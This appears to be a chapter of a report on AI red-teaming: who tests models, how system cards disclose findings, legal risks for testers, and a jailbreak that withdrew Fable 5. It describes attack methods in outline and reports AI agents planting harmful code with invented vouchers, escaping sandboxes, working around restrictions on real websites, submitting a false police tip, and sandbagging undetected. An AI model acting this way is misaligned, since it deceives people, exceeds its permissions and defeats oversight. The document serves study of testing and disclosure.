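By 2026 AI systems were also doing exploratory testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a program called rewind-attacker, in which a language model without safeguards plays the role of a human red-teamer. The attacker can call the target model up to 400 times, and when the target blocks it, it can go back to an earlier point and try another approach. Each task has a result that software can check, such as whether a victim's files are encrypted, so nobody has to judge whether an answer merely sounds dangerous. Fable 5.1 resisted these attacks about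 as well as Fable 5 did.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an automated attacker called GPT-Red, which OpenAI also uses to train its models to resist attacks. A model trained this way could learn to resist little beyond GPT-Red's kinds of attack, so OpenAI takes half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacker that wasn't used in the training. Astra resisted 99.79% of OpenAI's automated attacks that planted malicious instructions in outside material, up from 96.23%, which means failures fell from about one in 27 to one in 476. At the lower rate, an attacker who made a thousand attempts would still have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent.

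After an attack succeeds, someone has to decide whether the result breaks a rule. Ahmad and colleagues call this a key challenge because sometimes no rule exists and staff must decide whether to write one. Red-teamers testing GPT-4o's speech, for example, found that the model occasionally imitated the user's voice when it replied. OpenAI built a safeguard against this imitation and a test to detect it.

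The team that finds a problem often isn't the one that fixes it. Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and the product teams fix them. In one video-processing product, the red team found an outdated component that could have let an attacker reach internal systems through a malicious file. The product team updated the component and isolated it from the network. Microsoft put its Phi-3 models through several rounds of attack and repair. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that a repair can introduce new risks.

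OpenAI also reruns old jailbreaks on each new model, which is called regression testing. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Then the company decides whether to release the model. In April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because its abilities had increased so much, and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. In September OpenAI released Astra broadly, even though it was the company's first model to reach "Critical" on OpenAI's own scale of hacking ability. OpenAI argued that it had strengthened the safeguards enough to do so.

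Test results inform these decisions but don't settle them. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reviews Anthropic's risk assessments and writes that the company gathers a lot of data "and then we vibe". Mowshowitz thinks most of the decisions are good, but asks what score would have led to a different one.

Finally, the developer publishes a system card, a report on the tests and their results. The card for Fable 5.1 is more than 200 pages long and covers topics ranging from bomb-making requests to political bias. Anthropic notes in the card that its own staff ran most of the evaluations.

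### Testing by invitation

Anthropic also hired outside firms to attack Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to get the model to reproduce attacks on publicly documented software flaws. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete attack from Fable 5.1 alone. 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker asked for 200 pieces of harmful or potentially harmful information and got useful answers for two.

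Those are good results, though 74 hours is about two weeks of work for one person. Developers spend much longer on some risks. OpenAI counted more than 5,000 hours of testing across three campaigns for the biology safeguards on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in 2025.

Governments have their own testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes the access the company gave them under voluntary agreements. The UK institute received prototypes, models without guardrails and OpenAI's internal rules on biological misuse, and it could read the reasoning of the AI monitors that check for such misuse. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans accounts for misuse, so the testers could continue after an attack that would have got a customer banned.

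OpenAI and the institute met roughly once a week from May to August 2025. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked again, producing more than a dozen detailed reports. By the end, according to OpenAI, developing a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and triggered so many warnings that an ordinary attacker would probably have lost the account. A determined group could spread its attempts over many accounts, but that would at least take time and money.

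As an invited tester, CAISI found two security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI's own testing had missed. ChatGPT Agent operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI got early access to learn how it worked, and found the vulnerabilities after the release in July 2025. It first thought that other protections made both useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time, and it could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

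OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of the report. It credits CAISI's mix of skills for the discovery, because the attack relied on both ordinary software bugs and weaknesses in the AI. A team that specialised in only one could easily have dismissed its half of the problem.

Invited testers can examine a model before release only if the developer agrees. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to let the UK institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). A few weeks earlier, the institute had reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during its cybersecurity tests, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In one run, an agent tried to slip harmful code into a real open-source project and invented people to vouch for it, but a human rejected the code. The institute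 had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards.

Anthropic accepted part of the blame for that episode and paused some outside cyber tests. Nothing public shows that the episode led to the September refusal. Anthropic and the UK institute evidently kept working together, because the November card for Fable 5.2 has a section on the institute's testing. But the institute couldn't require Anthropic to give it access to Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic could release the model without the institute's testing.

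Outside testers also differ in how much control they have over publication. A contractor's findings usually reach the public as a few lines in the developer's system card, and outside testers have often signed nondisclosure agreements. The UK institute can publish results that embarrass the developer. For example, it disclosed that its researchers developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. The Decoder reported that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test.

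### The three kinds of tester compared

| | Developer's staff | Invited testers | Uninvited testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | From early training onwards | Usually shortly before release, sometimes after | After release |
| Access to internals | Potentially everything | Whatever the developer grants | What a customer sees |
| Safeguards | On or off | On or off, by agreement | On |
| Choice of target | The developer's list of risks | Mostly the developer's list, with suggestions | Anything |
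| Incentives | A safe product, released on time | More contracts or continued access | Publicity, sales, bounties or a cause |
| Who judges severity | The developer | Usually the developer | The finder, then the developer and the public |
| What the public sees | Whatever the developer selects | A summary, or a government tester's own report | Whatever the finder selects |
| Power to fix | Can change the product or delay it | Can advise the people who do | Can report and publicise |

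Testing early gives staff time to retrain a model, which they may not have a week before launch. But early testers attack a version that customers will never use. Ahmad and colleagues point out that only the released product fully reflects the safeguards in force, including monitoring and account bans. The UK institute encountered this problem with GPT-5.5. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times after learning of the jailbreak, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking how effective the final version was. An uninvited firm can test the real product from its first day, but by then everyone else can use it too.

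Access to internals mostly saves time, because a tester who can read a monitor's reasoning knows why an attack failed and can improve the next one. Uninvited testers may not know which model they are testing. Fable 5 passed some requests to the older Opus 4.8 when its classifiers detected a risky subject, and *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 as a result. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%, so a tester who missed this would have published Opus 4.8's score as Fable 5's.

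Turning safeguards off shows how much each layer contributes. When Anthropic sent Fable 5.1 harmful requests with no standing instructions, 94.67% of the responses were harmless, compared with 99.53% on the claude.ai website, where the model gets extra safety instructions with every conversation. Harmful responses therefore fell from about one in 19 to one in 213, before counting the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic adds for the public. Quoting the first figure would exaggerate the risk to people using the website, but it is relevant to companies building their own products on the model, because they have to write their own instructions.

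Testers choose targets based on what they expect to go wrong. At OpenAI, staff usually set the first priorities because they know the early results, and outside experts then narrow or broaden them. Uninvited testers can ignore these priorities. They may look at a use that no one at the company had considered, but they may also choose whatever will get the most attention, and dull problems such as poor legal advice rarely make the news.

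A developer's staff want the product to be safe, but they work for a company that wants it released. A red-teamer who finds something serious in the last week before release creates a lot of trouble for colleagues. Invited testers also have reason to be polite, because the developer chooses whom to invite next time. Ahmad and colleagues mention that testers who see a model early may gain an advantage in their own research or business, which could also sway them. An uninvited firm has none of these reasons to be lenient, though it often has a product to sell.

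It matters who judges the severity of a finding, as an example in the Fable 5.1 card shows. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and decided that one was only the repair of a vulnerability, which its policy allows. In the other ten, the testers had split a forbidden task into requests that were each permitted. Six of those sessions produced no working attack, and the other four succeeded only with help from a weaker model. Anthropic also expected less capable models to do about as well unaided.

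Anthropic may well be right, and it published enough detail for readers to disagree. But it also wrote the policy, reviewed the evidence and wrote the summary. An attacker using the same method against a company wouldn't care whether each request complied with the policy. The card also includes no test of weaker models on their own to support that last expectation. If Trajectory Labs had worked uninvited, it could have published the result under the headline "11 breaks", and Anthropic would have had to argue the point in public.

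Outside testers whom the developer didn't invite have the most freedom over what to publish, although bounty hunters give up some of it in exchange for payment. These testers can also withhold findings, and an outside firm is no more obliged than a developer to report failed attacks.

Only the developer can fix a hosted model, so testers depend on its staff to act on what they find. An invited tester usually knows which engineer to call, which helps explain how OpenAI could fix the problems CAISI found in a day. An uninvited tester may have to start by submitting a web form. Publicizing a flaw can speed up the repair, but attackers also learn where to look.

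### One flaw, three finders

Suppose a jailbreak gets a new chatbot to write convincing scripts for bank fraud. It works 30% of the time on the model alone but 5% of the time in the finished product, where a classifier catches most of the scripts.

If staff find the jailbreak two months before release, they can run it 1,000 times each on the bare model and the product, and expect about 300 successes on the first and 50 on the second. They can then see that the classifier blocks most of the attacks that get past the model, and that the model needs retraining. They retrain it, run the attack another 1,000 times and get no successes, which means the true rate is probably below 0.3%. They also add the prompts to their regression tests. No customer encounters the problem, and the public probably never hears of it, though the system card may show a slightly better score.

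Now suppose staff miss it and a contractor finds it ten days before launch. The contractor, working with account bans switched off, succeeds in 20 of 400 attempts, enough to estimate the success rate at roughly 3% to 8%. The developer has no time to retrain the model, so it adjusts the classifier. The contractor may not get to test the final version. The developer decides how serious the problem was and describes it in a paragraph of the system card.

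An uninvited firm finds the jailbreak a month after launch. If the developer suspends its account after 20 attempts, the firm has a 64% chance of having seen the jailbreak work at least once and only a 26% chance of having seen it work twice. It can't test the model without the classifier, so it doesn't know that the underlying weakness is six times as large. When the firm reports its results, the developer's staff try the prompt ten times and have about a 60% chance of getting only refusals. Meanwhile, anyone else who has found the same prompt can use it.

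Late discovery therefore costs the most and comes with the worst evidence. But if neither the staff nor the contractor found the flaw, it would otherwise go unreported. Fable 5 is the best-known real example. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said that the US government, the UK institute and other outside organisations had attacked the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for thousands of hours before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Within days, an outside report had led to the models' withdrawal. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that a new classifier blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases.

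### What developers reveal about their own findings

Developers do disclose unfavourable findings about their own models in system cards. OpenAI disclosed that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's and that, when testers pushed it to, the model could deliberately underperform on a test without the monitors detecting it. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that an outside partner had seen Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated that incident low severity.

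Developers sometimes correct the cards as well. Within three weeks of publishing the Astra card, OpenAI replaced some health scores because it had set up the tests wrongly. It also added a warning that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable everywhere. The card lists each change with its date, so readers who relied on the first version can see what was wrong with it.

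Checking a developer's original numbers is much harder because outsiders mostly lack the test prompts and can't get the model versions without safeguards. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by researchers at the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares the Fable 5 card with earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent and verifiable the documents are and does not evaluate the models. A review like this can show that a developer left out a sample size, but it can't show that the developer's score is wrong.

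Google has drawn more complaints about openness. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* provides for involving outside parties "where required or appropriate", which gives the company wide discretion. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, apparently breaking promises it had made to governments. Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that the documents would follow.

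Google published considerably more with its next major model. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, AI research and harmful manipulation, with an exploratory look at misalignment. Mowshowitz still objected that Google hadn't named its outside testers. Named testers could at least confirm Google's account and say they had seen nothing alarming. Google may have promised some of them confidentiality, but it could ask them to waive it.

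Findings are hardest to disclose when the testing itself has harmed somebody. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that several models, including Mythos 5, had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs. OpenAI tightened its controls after AI agents in one of its evaluations broke into Hugging Face the same month.

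Anthropic then built a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment, stops the task and alerts a person, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It also searched the transcripts of recent internal tests. In tests that used its own sandbox tools, it found no case of a model breaking through to outside systems, though some models had exploited mistakes in how staff had set up the sandboxes.

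Anthropic reported more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). It said Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

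In one of these cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026).

The police have the stronger argument. Software companies ask people who find a flaw to keep quiet for 45 or 90 days because attackers could exploit it before it is fixed. That reason hardly applies to privately telling a police department that a tip it received is false, and a detective could have wasted those two months on the tip. Anthropic's best defence is that it first had to find the tip among a huge number of transcripts. That would excuse only the time spent looking. Having to search also suggests that nobody was watching the model closely enough when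 it submitted the tip.

Outside testers would have had little chance of finding these incidents, because they happened in the developer's private tests and internal work. The website owners might have noticed something odd, but they would have struggled to trace it to Claude. The public depends almost entirely on the developer to look for this kind of failure and disclose it.

### Is closed testing security theatre?

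In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and several colleagues surveyed the research literature and recent industry cases and found little agreement about what AI red-teaming involves. They accept that companies may do it well in private, but argue that presenting it as a cure for every possible risk verges on "security theater", a display that makes people feel safe without making them much safer. They propose a set of questions for anyone planning or reporting a red-teaming exercise.

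Developers have largely conceded the point. Ahmad and colleagues cite the paper and agree that red-teaming is "not a panacea". They add that it needs thresholds set by someone outside the company and a way to hold people accountable for the risks it uncovers. Bullwinkel and colleagues go further, writing that the work of securing AI will never be complete. They argue that a determined attacker can always find a way in, so the aim is to make attacks cost more than they are worth. This is a sensible goal, and most computer security works the same way.

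A customer who reads that a model went through "thousands of hours" of red-teaming learns very little without knowing the testers' skill, access and targets. The UK institute broke GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours, while thousands of hours of work on Fable 5 missed a technique that somebody reported within days of launch. "No universal jailbreak" is also a narrower result than it sounds, since plenty of harmful jailbreaks work on only one kind of request.

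Sven Cattell, who helped design the coordinated flaw disclosure process, also objects that developers can't test for all the ways people will use a general-purpose model because they can't foresee them all. Developers reply that they give some testers open-ended instructions for this reason, and Ahmad and colleagues list discovering new risks as one of red-teaming's main purposes. This helps, but a few dozen invited experts can't imitate millions of customers, many of whom reach the model through other companies' products. Some problems will appear only after release, which is a strong reason to let outsiders keep testing then.

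The make-up of developers' teams also limits their testing. Majumdar and colleagues note that most testing happens in English and that many company red-teamers know little about law, history or other cultures. Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch as well as English, and found that English-only safety training carried over surprisingly well to the other languages. Anthropic tests harmful requests in seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Korean. Those are all major languages, and Bullwinkel and colleagues say Microsoft's finding may not hold for languages with less training data.

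Ahmad and colleagues also defend some secrecy, because red-teaming produces details that criminals could misuse. As with the private jailbreak bounties, this risk justifies withholding prompts and dangerous answers, but not who did the testing, how long they had, which version they attacked or how often they succeeded. Anthropic published most of these facts about Trajectory Labs' work without explaining how to carry out the attacks.

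## Is it allowed to test someone else's AI product without permission?

The developer's rules usually forbid it. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a Stanford HAI policy brief from February 2025, reports that companies did not let researchers jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, even to find out whether those products endangered US national security. Breaking a company's rules isn't necessarily a crime, but the company may close the tester's account or sue, and the government may prosecute.

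Protection against one of these risks often doesn't cover the others. Even if federal prosecutors promise not to charge a researcher, OpenAI can still close the researcher's account.

### Losing the account

Everyone who opens a chatbot account accepts its terms of service, a contract that includes a usage policy on what people may ask for. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited much of what red-teamers do, including jailbreaking. The companies wrote these rules to deter criminals, but the rules also apply to researchers.

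Longpre and colleagues knew of four companies that had suspended accounts during public-interest research: OpenAI, Anthropic, Midjourney and the chatbot maker Inflection. Longpre's team withheld most of the details to protect the affected researchers' anonymity, so readers can't compare the two sides' versions of events.

The paper does describe one case. The artist Reid Southen and the writer Gary Marcus reported that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney then repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so Southen soon lost hundreds of dollars, and it blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open new accounts. Southen co-wrote the paper, so this is partly Southen's own account.

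Midjourney's terms warned users who knowingly infringe someone's intellectual property, and cost the company money by doing so, that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Read literally, this targets infringers rather than researchers, but the obvious way to show that an image generator copies films is to make it copy them. Longpre and colleagues took the new wording as a threat against that kind of test.

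Enforcement can also affect people who aren't attacking an AI system. In October 2026, users of OpenAI's coding agent Codex began reporting warnings and bans for "cyber abuse", according to VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026), which summarises reporting by 404 Media. One of them had been using Codex to work out how Samsung's smart televisions operate. An OpenAI engineer replied that the company allows such work, that the blocks were "mostly accidental" and that a fix was coming. If OpenAI's systems can wrongly flag someone studying a television, they will probably also wrongly flag a tester who is trying to get the model to produce malware.

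Bans also make rare behaviours harder to detect. A tester needs 299 tries for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in a hundred tries on average. If the company closes each account after 20 tries, that takes 15 accounts.

Some testers avoid the problem by downloading a model and running it on their own computers, which helped make Meta's Llama 2 a popular target in 2024. But nobody can download Claude, and testers learn nothing from a downloaded model about the classifiers and other safeguards in another company's product.

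It is hard to know how much good research the terms prevent, because projects that never start can't be counted. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who chose tamer tests, such as ones on text instead of images, or who told only close contacts what they had found. These impressions come from informal conversations with people who did the research anyway. They also say that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax, and many jailbreak studies came out despite the rules. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, plausibly reply that much of this work comes from labs with direct connections to the companies, while thousands of less well-connected researchers may be unwilling to take the risk.

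### Computer-crime law in the United States

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a US anti-hacking law, covers people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. Companies can sue under it, and many violations are also crimes.

The law clearly covers someone who breaks into a server. It is much less clear how it applies to a paying customer who logs in normally and types something the terms forbid. The developer could argue that it authorised only the uses its terms allow, and the customer could answer that the developer provided the account and the box to type in. Longpre and colleagues think developers could sue in such cases, but acknowledge that the legal analysis is complicated. The developer's case is probably stronger against someone who opens a new account after a ban, because the ban clearly withdrew permission.

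When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI tried to get the case dismissed partly by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. OpenAI made this allegation in its own defence, not in a lawsuit against a tester. Still, a graduate student facing a similar accusation probably couldn't afford the lawyers that a large newspaper can.

As for criminal prosecution, the Justice Department announced in 2022 that "good-faith security research should not be charged". To qualify, a researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability. The work must be designed to avoid harm, and the researcher must use the results primarily to promote security or safety.

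Check Point's work on Lockdown Mode fits this definition well. The test in which researchers posed as 13-year-old boys planning violence fits badly, because a chatbot that helps such a boy has a content flaw but no obvious security flaw. A test of whether a chatbot gives women worse career advice fits badly for the same reason. The bounty platform HackerOne has pressed the department to explain how the policy applies to AI. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* quotes the company's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, as saying the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

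The gap probably matters little in court. A prosecutor has little reason to charge someone for asking a chatbot about careers, and a bias test may not bypass any safeguard. But a cautious university lawyer who reads the definition may tell a researcher not to go ahead.

Even for security research, the policy only guides federal prosecutors. It doesn't stop a company from suing, and there are similar state laws. Other countries have their own laws. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires reports of incidents involving high-risk AI, as Longpre and colleagues note in their paper on FLARE-AI. That requirement doesn't give outsiders permission to look for failures.

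### The copyright rule

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids bypassing technical measures, such as DVD encryption, that control access to copyrighted works. AI models run on software, which is also copyrighted, so researchers worried that a jailbreak might break this rule. The US Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions every three years, and good-faith security research already has one.

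In the round that ended in October 2024, Jonathan Weiss asked for an exemption for research on bias in generative AI. HackerOne and two other organisations wanted it to cover other harmful outputs too, such as sexual images. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) records that the Justice Department's computer-crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of such research. A trade association for app makers opposed the exemption. Two bodies concerned with the encryption on DVDs and Blu-ray discs opposed it to the extent that it would let people circumvent AI used in copy protection.

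The Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, recommended refusing the exemption, and the Librarian of Congress agreed. Perlmutter accepted that the research was important, but found that section 1201 did not appear to cover what the researchers wanted to do. The obstacles they described came from companies' terms of service and how the companies enforced them, and a copyright exemption can't restore a suspended account. A Copyright Office official, Suzy Wilson, said the refusal was not a judgement on the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reported that Perlmutter suggested legislators or another agency might be better placed to act.

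Testers therefore lost the exemption but gained a useful reading of the law. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* lists three common techniques that, in the Office's view, don't violate section 1201 on their own:

- using jailbreak prompts or prompt injection to get past a model's safeguards
- opening a new account after a ban
- getting round limits on how fast a user can send requests

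In its post, the center treats this as a victory for the Hacking Policy Council, which had asked for the clarification, but concedes that an exemption would have been better. A tester who receives a legal threat under section 1201 can cite the Office's view but not a regulation, and the CFAA still applies.

The Office's reading also doesn't cover tests that involve breaking encryption. If a smart speaker stores its AI model in encrypted form, a researcher who breaks the encryption to look for a security hole may be able to rely on the existing exemption, but one looking for racial bias probably can't.

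For the next round of exemptions, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* gives supporters of ten proposed classes until 7 December 2026 to file their first comments, and opponents until 22 February 2027. The security research exemption appears in the Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions*. The Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one on repairing medical devices, so security researchers should keep theirs until October 2030. The last request for an AI research exemption failed on the objection that section 1201 isn't what stops the researchers, and any new request would have to overcome the same objection.

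### Safe harbours

If the companies' own terms are the main obstacle, the companies can remove it by offering a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith and follow stated rules.

In a 2024 paper, Longpre and colleagues examined seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Inflection, Midjourney and Cohere. According to Stanford HAI's brief on the paper, none offered researchers comprehensive protection. The existing safe harbours mostly covered traditional security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which makes their promises much less reassuring. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft of the paper.

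The paper proposed two commitments for companies. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers, treat their work as authorised under the CFAA, and waive any conflicting terms. If someone else sued a researcher, the company would publicly confirm that the researcher had acted in good faith. Under a technical safe harbour, the company would try not to penalise researchers' accounts, offer a transparent appeal, and restore accounts it had suspended by mistake.

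More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for a safe harbour. By June, Klyman and colleagues reported that some companies supported the idea but several had indicated they wouldn't change their policies until the government made them.

HackerOne (2026) launched a voluntary alternative, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, on 20 January 2026. A company that adopts it declares good-faith AI research authorised and agrees not to take legal action over it. It also grants researchers limited exemptions from its terms of service and supports them if third parties bring claims over authorised work. HackerOne's guidance says the safe harbour covers attempts to bypass safety measures and produce unintended outputs, so it protects many tests that the Justice Department's policy may miss. The guidance also says a company should not decide alone whether someone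 acted in good faith, and may not withdraw protection retroactively.

It is unclear how many testers HackerOne's safe harbour for AI protects. The company's announcement named no adopters and mentioned Anthropic only as a customer. New programmes on HackerOne get its older safe harbour for ordinary security research by default, but they have to opt in to the AI one. Testers can check whether a company has done so by looking for a badge on its programme page.

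The promise also covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If Gap adopted it, Gap could authorise tests of its own website, but it couldn't give permission on behalf of Sierra, whose software ran Gap's shopping assistant, or the company that made the underlying model. A tester who types one prompt into a shop's chatbot may therefore need permission from the shop, the chatbot's software supplier and the model's maker.

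The table shows how far each measure helps with each risk.

| Measure | Account ban | Lawsuit by the developer | Federal prosecution | Covers tests for bias or harmful content? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department policy (2022) | No help | No help | Protects good-faith security research | Doubtful |
| Copyright Office's reading (2024) | No help | Helps against section 1201 claims | Helps against section 1201 charges | Yes, if the tester uses only the listed techniques |
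| Technical safe harbour (proposed 2024) | Protects the account | No help | No help | Yes |
| HackerOne's AI safe harbour (2026) | Limited exemptions from the terms | Adopters promise not to sue | No direct protection, but the company has authorised the access | Yes |

### What the leading developers allow in 2026

In the Edinburgh survey of AI companies, 67% of policies that mentioned AI promised safe harbour, compared with 18% of those that didn't. But such a promise may cover only security research.

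When HackerOne launched its framework, CyberScoop reported that Anthropic and OpenAI generally controlled their own programmes more tightly. Anthropic's disclosure policy defined good-faith research as testing "for the sole purpose" of identifying a reportable vulnerability, and the company expected researchers to do no more than necessary to prove that the vulnerability existed. Anthropic moved to a public bounty in May, but jailbreaks were out of scope.

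Anthropic also changed its usage policy in autumn 2026, for the first time in over a year. The policy now restricts "sustained and needless" abuse of Claude, according to TechSpot's *Being mean to AI could get you banned*. Insulting Claude for an hour to test its safeguards is presumably not needless, but a red-teamer might have to explain the purpose to Anthropic after losing the account.

OpenAI publicly welcomes vulnerability reports from "hackers acting in good faith", and its Safety Bug Bounty also invites reports of some other problems. For the tests it commissions, OpenAI picks from a network of outsiders who have applied and passed its vetting. Some of them may work as little as five to ten hours a year.

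An invitation to report a flaw falls short of permission to look for one. Someone who finds a jailbreak for ChatGPT has more places to report it than in 2024, but may still have to compare a usage policy, a contract and several sets of bounty rules to work out whether OpenAI allowed the test.

### The case for limits

Developers have good reasons to be careful with these promises. Criminals would also claim to be doing research, and a company that exempted everyone who made that claim couldn't enforce its bans. Testing can also harm bystanders. Someone confirming that a chatbot leaks other people's messages will probably see at least one of those messages. Agents can do more damage, as the UK AI Security Institute found when one targeted a real open-source project during its tests.

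Researchers answer that a safe harbour should depend on what people do, not on what they call themselves. Under the rules that Longpre and colleagues propose, a tester must report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. A tester who comes across someone else's data must stop, report it immediately and delete all copies. A fraudster who sells what the model produced would break these rules, so the company could still sue. Klyman and colleagues add that foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway, and that without outside testing nobody else would know about them. Their claim that safety testing brings no additional safety risks is too strong, because a tester can publish a jailbreak that no criminal had found, or lose control of an agent.

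The researchers' answer works well for lawsuits because a court can later review what the tester did, and a company gives up very little by promising not to sue people who followed its rules.

Bans are a harder problem because when a classifier detects someone extracting instructions for a biological weapon, the company has to act at once, before it could receive a report or judge the person's good faith. Longpre and colleagues suggest two solutions. Trusted bodies such as universities could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility if they misuse their access. The University of Michigan already plays a similar role for researchers who study Meta's social media data. Alternatively, companies could keep banning people immediately but offer a transparent appeal, ideally with independent review.

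Advance approval would suit a university lab, but it would be little use to the Melbourne lawyer who did well in Gray Swan's contests, or to a customer who finds a flaw by accident. Anyone can appeal, though a tester could lose weeks waiting for a decision. A company could offer both.

### Illegal images

Sexual images of children are the hardest case, because a company's permission can't make the test legal. A company's safe harbour limits only its own lawsuits, so it is no defence against a criminal charge. Some of the offences involved carry strict liability, which means prosecutors don't have to prove criminal intent. In the FLARE-AI paper, Longpre and colleagues warn that this may apply to AI-generated images as well as real ones, which is why merely holding the evidence is risky. According to the 2024 safe-harbour paper, knowingly asking a model for certain content can also be a crime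 in some places, even for red-teamers.

Good testing practice increases the legal risk when the outputs are illegal images. A careful tester normally repeats an attack to measure its success rate, saves every output with its date and sends the evidence to the developer. Any of those steps could be an offence with such images, and an automated loop could produce a huge collection of them overnight.

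Longpre and colleagues credit only one of the 12 reporting systems in the FLARE-AI paper, the AI Incident Database, with guidance on such material, although they mention that Google's vulnerability programme directs researchers to a separate channel for illegal content. The first stage of the FLARE-AI form includes a question about such images, so that the form can redirect finders before they describe the flaw in detail.

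Image generators produce this material, and it is already causing serious harm, so somebody needs to test for it. The 2024 paper asks governments to issue clear guidelines and, where appropriate, to protect responsible testing of illegal content. It says guaranteed protection may require legislation, but a policy statement like the Justice Department's in 2022 could also work. Without either, an outsider who suspects that a product will generate such images should report the suspicion to the authorities and not try to confirm it.

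## What happened when a reported jailbreak took a model off the market?

On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic switched it off for everyone. The US government had just barred foreign nationals from using the model, after hearing that Amazon researchers had got past its safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, called this the first time the government had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide use. Fable 5 stayed offline until 1 July.

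### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to organisations in Project Glasswing, which lets trusted companies use Anthropic's best hacking models to find and fix their own vulnerabilities. A serious enough jailbreak of Fable 5 would therefore give the public capabilities that Anthropic had reserved for those companies.

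Amazon was an unusual outside tester because it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, supplied much of its computing and was one of the first Glasswing partners. Within two days of the release, Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities during what looked like ordinary defensive work.

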